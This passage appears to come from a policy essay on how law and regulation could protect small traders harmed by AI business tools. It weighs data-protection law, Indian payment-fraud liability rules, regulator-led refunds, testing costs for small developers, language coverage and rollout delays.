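Data-protection laws in Kenya, Nigeria and Ghana give people some protection from important decisions that software makes about them without human involvement. A trader might use these laws if an automated lender turns them down. The laws help much less when an AI tool's advice leads to a bad tomato order, because the trader made the final decision. Rules written specifically for AI may not fill the gap soon. India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025, for example, rely mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures.

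Financial rules can offer stronger protection. In 2017 India's central bank told banks that they, not the customer, must prove who was at fault for an unauthorised electronic payment. A customer who reported fraud by an outsider within three working days owed nothing. A similar rule for payment assistants would give providers a good reason to report failed and duplicate payments accurately. But it would do little for an owner whose profit figure has been wrong for months, because the owner must notice the error before reporting it.

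Small losses are also rarely worth suing over. An owner who spent a ten-hour day in court to recover 600 shillings lost on tomatoes would give up working time worth 500 shillings. A regulator could instead test the tool and order the provider to refund every affected user. This would require providers to keep records of what the tool told people, and users to trust them with those records.

### Higher prices, slower access and the trader's own judgement

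The strongest objection to legal duties is that they could leave traders with fewer tools. Automatic checks are cheap. Model use for the example stall's questions can cost as little as 2.4 cents a week, so tripling it would add about 5 cents. Independent testing is harder for small developers to afford because it costs about the same for a small app as for a large one. A $20,000 test would cost 2 cents per business for the million that use Meta's agent, but $20 per user for a local app with a thousand users. A duty to pay for testing could therefore drive out small developers who understand their market better than Meta does. Public money for shared tests would avoid much of this problem.

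Liability could also lead providers to drop the users they serve worst. If a company must pay for every mistake in spoken Luganda, it may stop offering Luganda, and a trader in Kampala would lose a tool that was still better than guessing. Requiring companies to publish their error rates in each language would be less likely to have this effect, though many traders would never see the figures.

Delaying a useful tool also costs traders money. If a tool would raise an average stall's profit by 150 shillings a week, keeping it off the market for six months costs each owner about 3,900 shillings. A randomised rollout avoids some of this loss because half of the traders get the tool immediately. It makes most sense when nobody knows whether the tool helps, as with the Kenyan mentor. A provider that fixes a known bookkeeping error should give the fix to everyone at once.

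Some traders may feel that these safeguards treat them as incapable. That complaint is fair when a rule stops them from making a choice, such as a ban on AI advice for people without a school certificate, but it is much weaker against a rule that a tool must report a failed payment. A supermarket chain has accountants and lawyers to check its software, and nobody takes that as an insult to the owner. The limit on putting all the stock money into one product could be a default that the owner can switch off, since the owner may know, for example, that a wedding next Saturday will need a lot of tomatoes.
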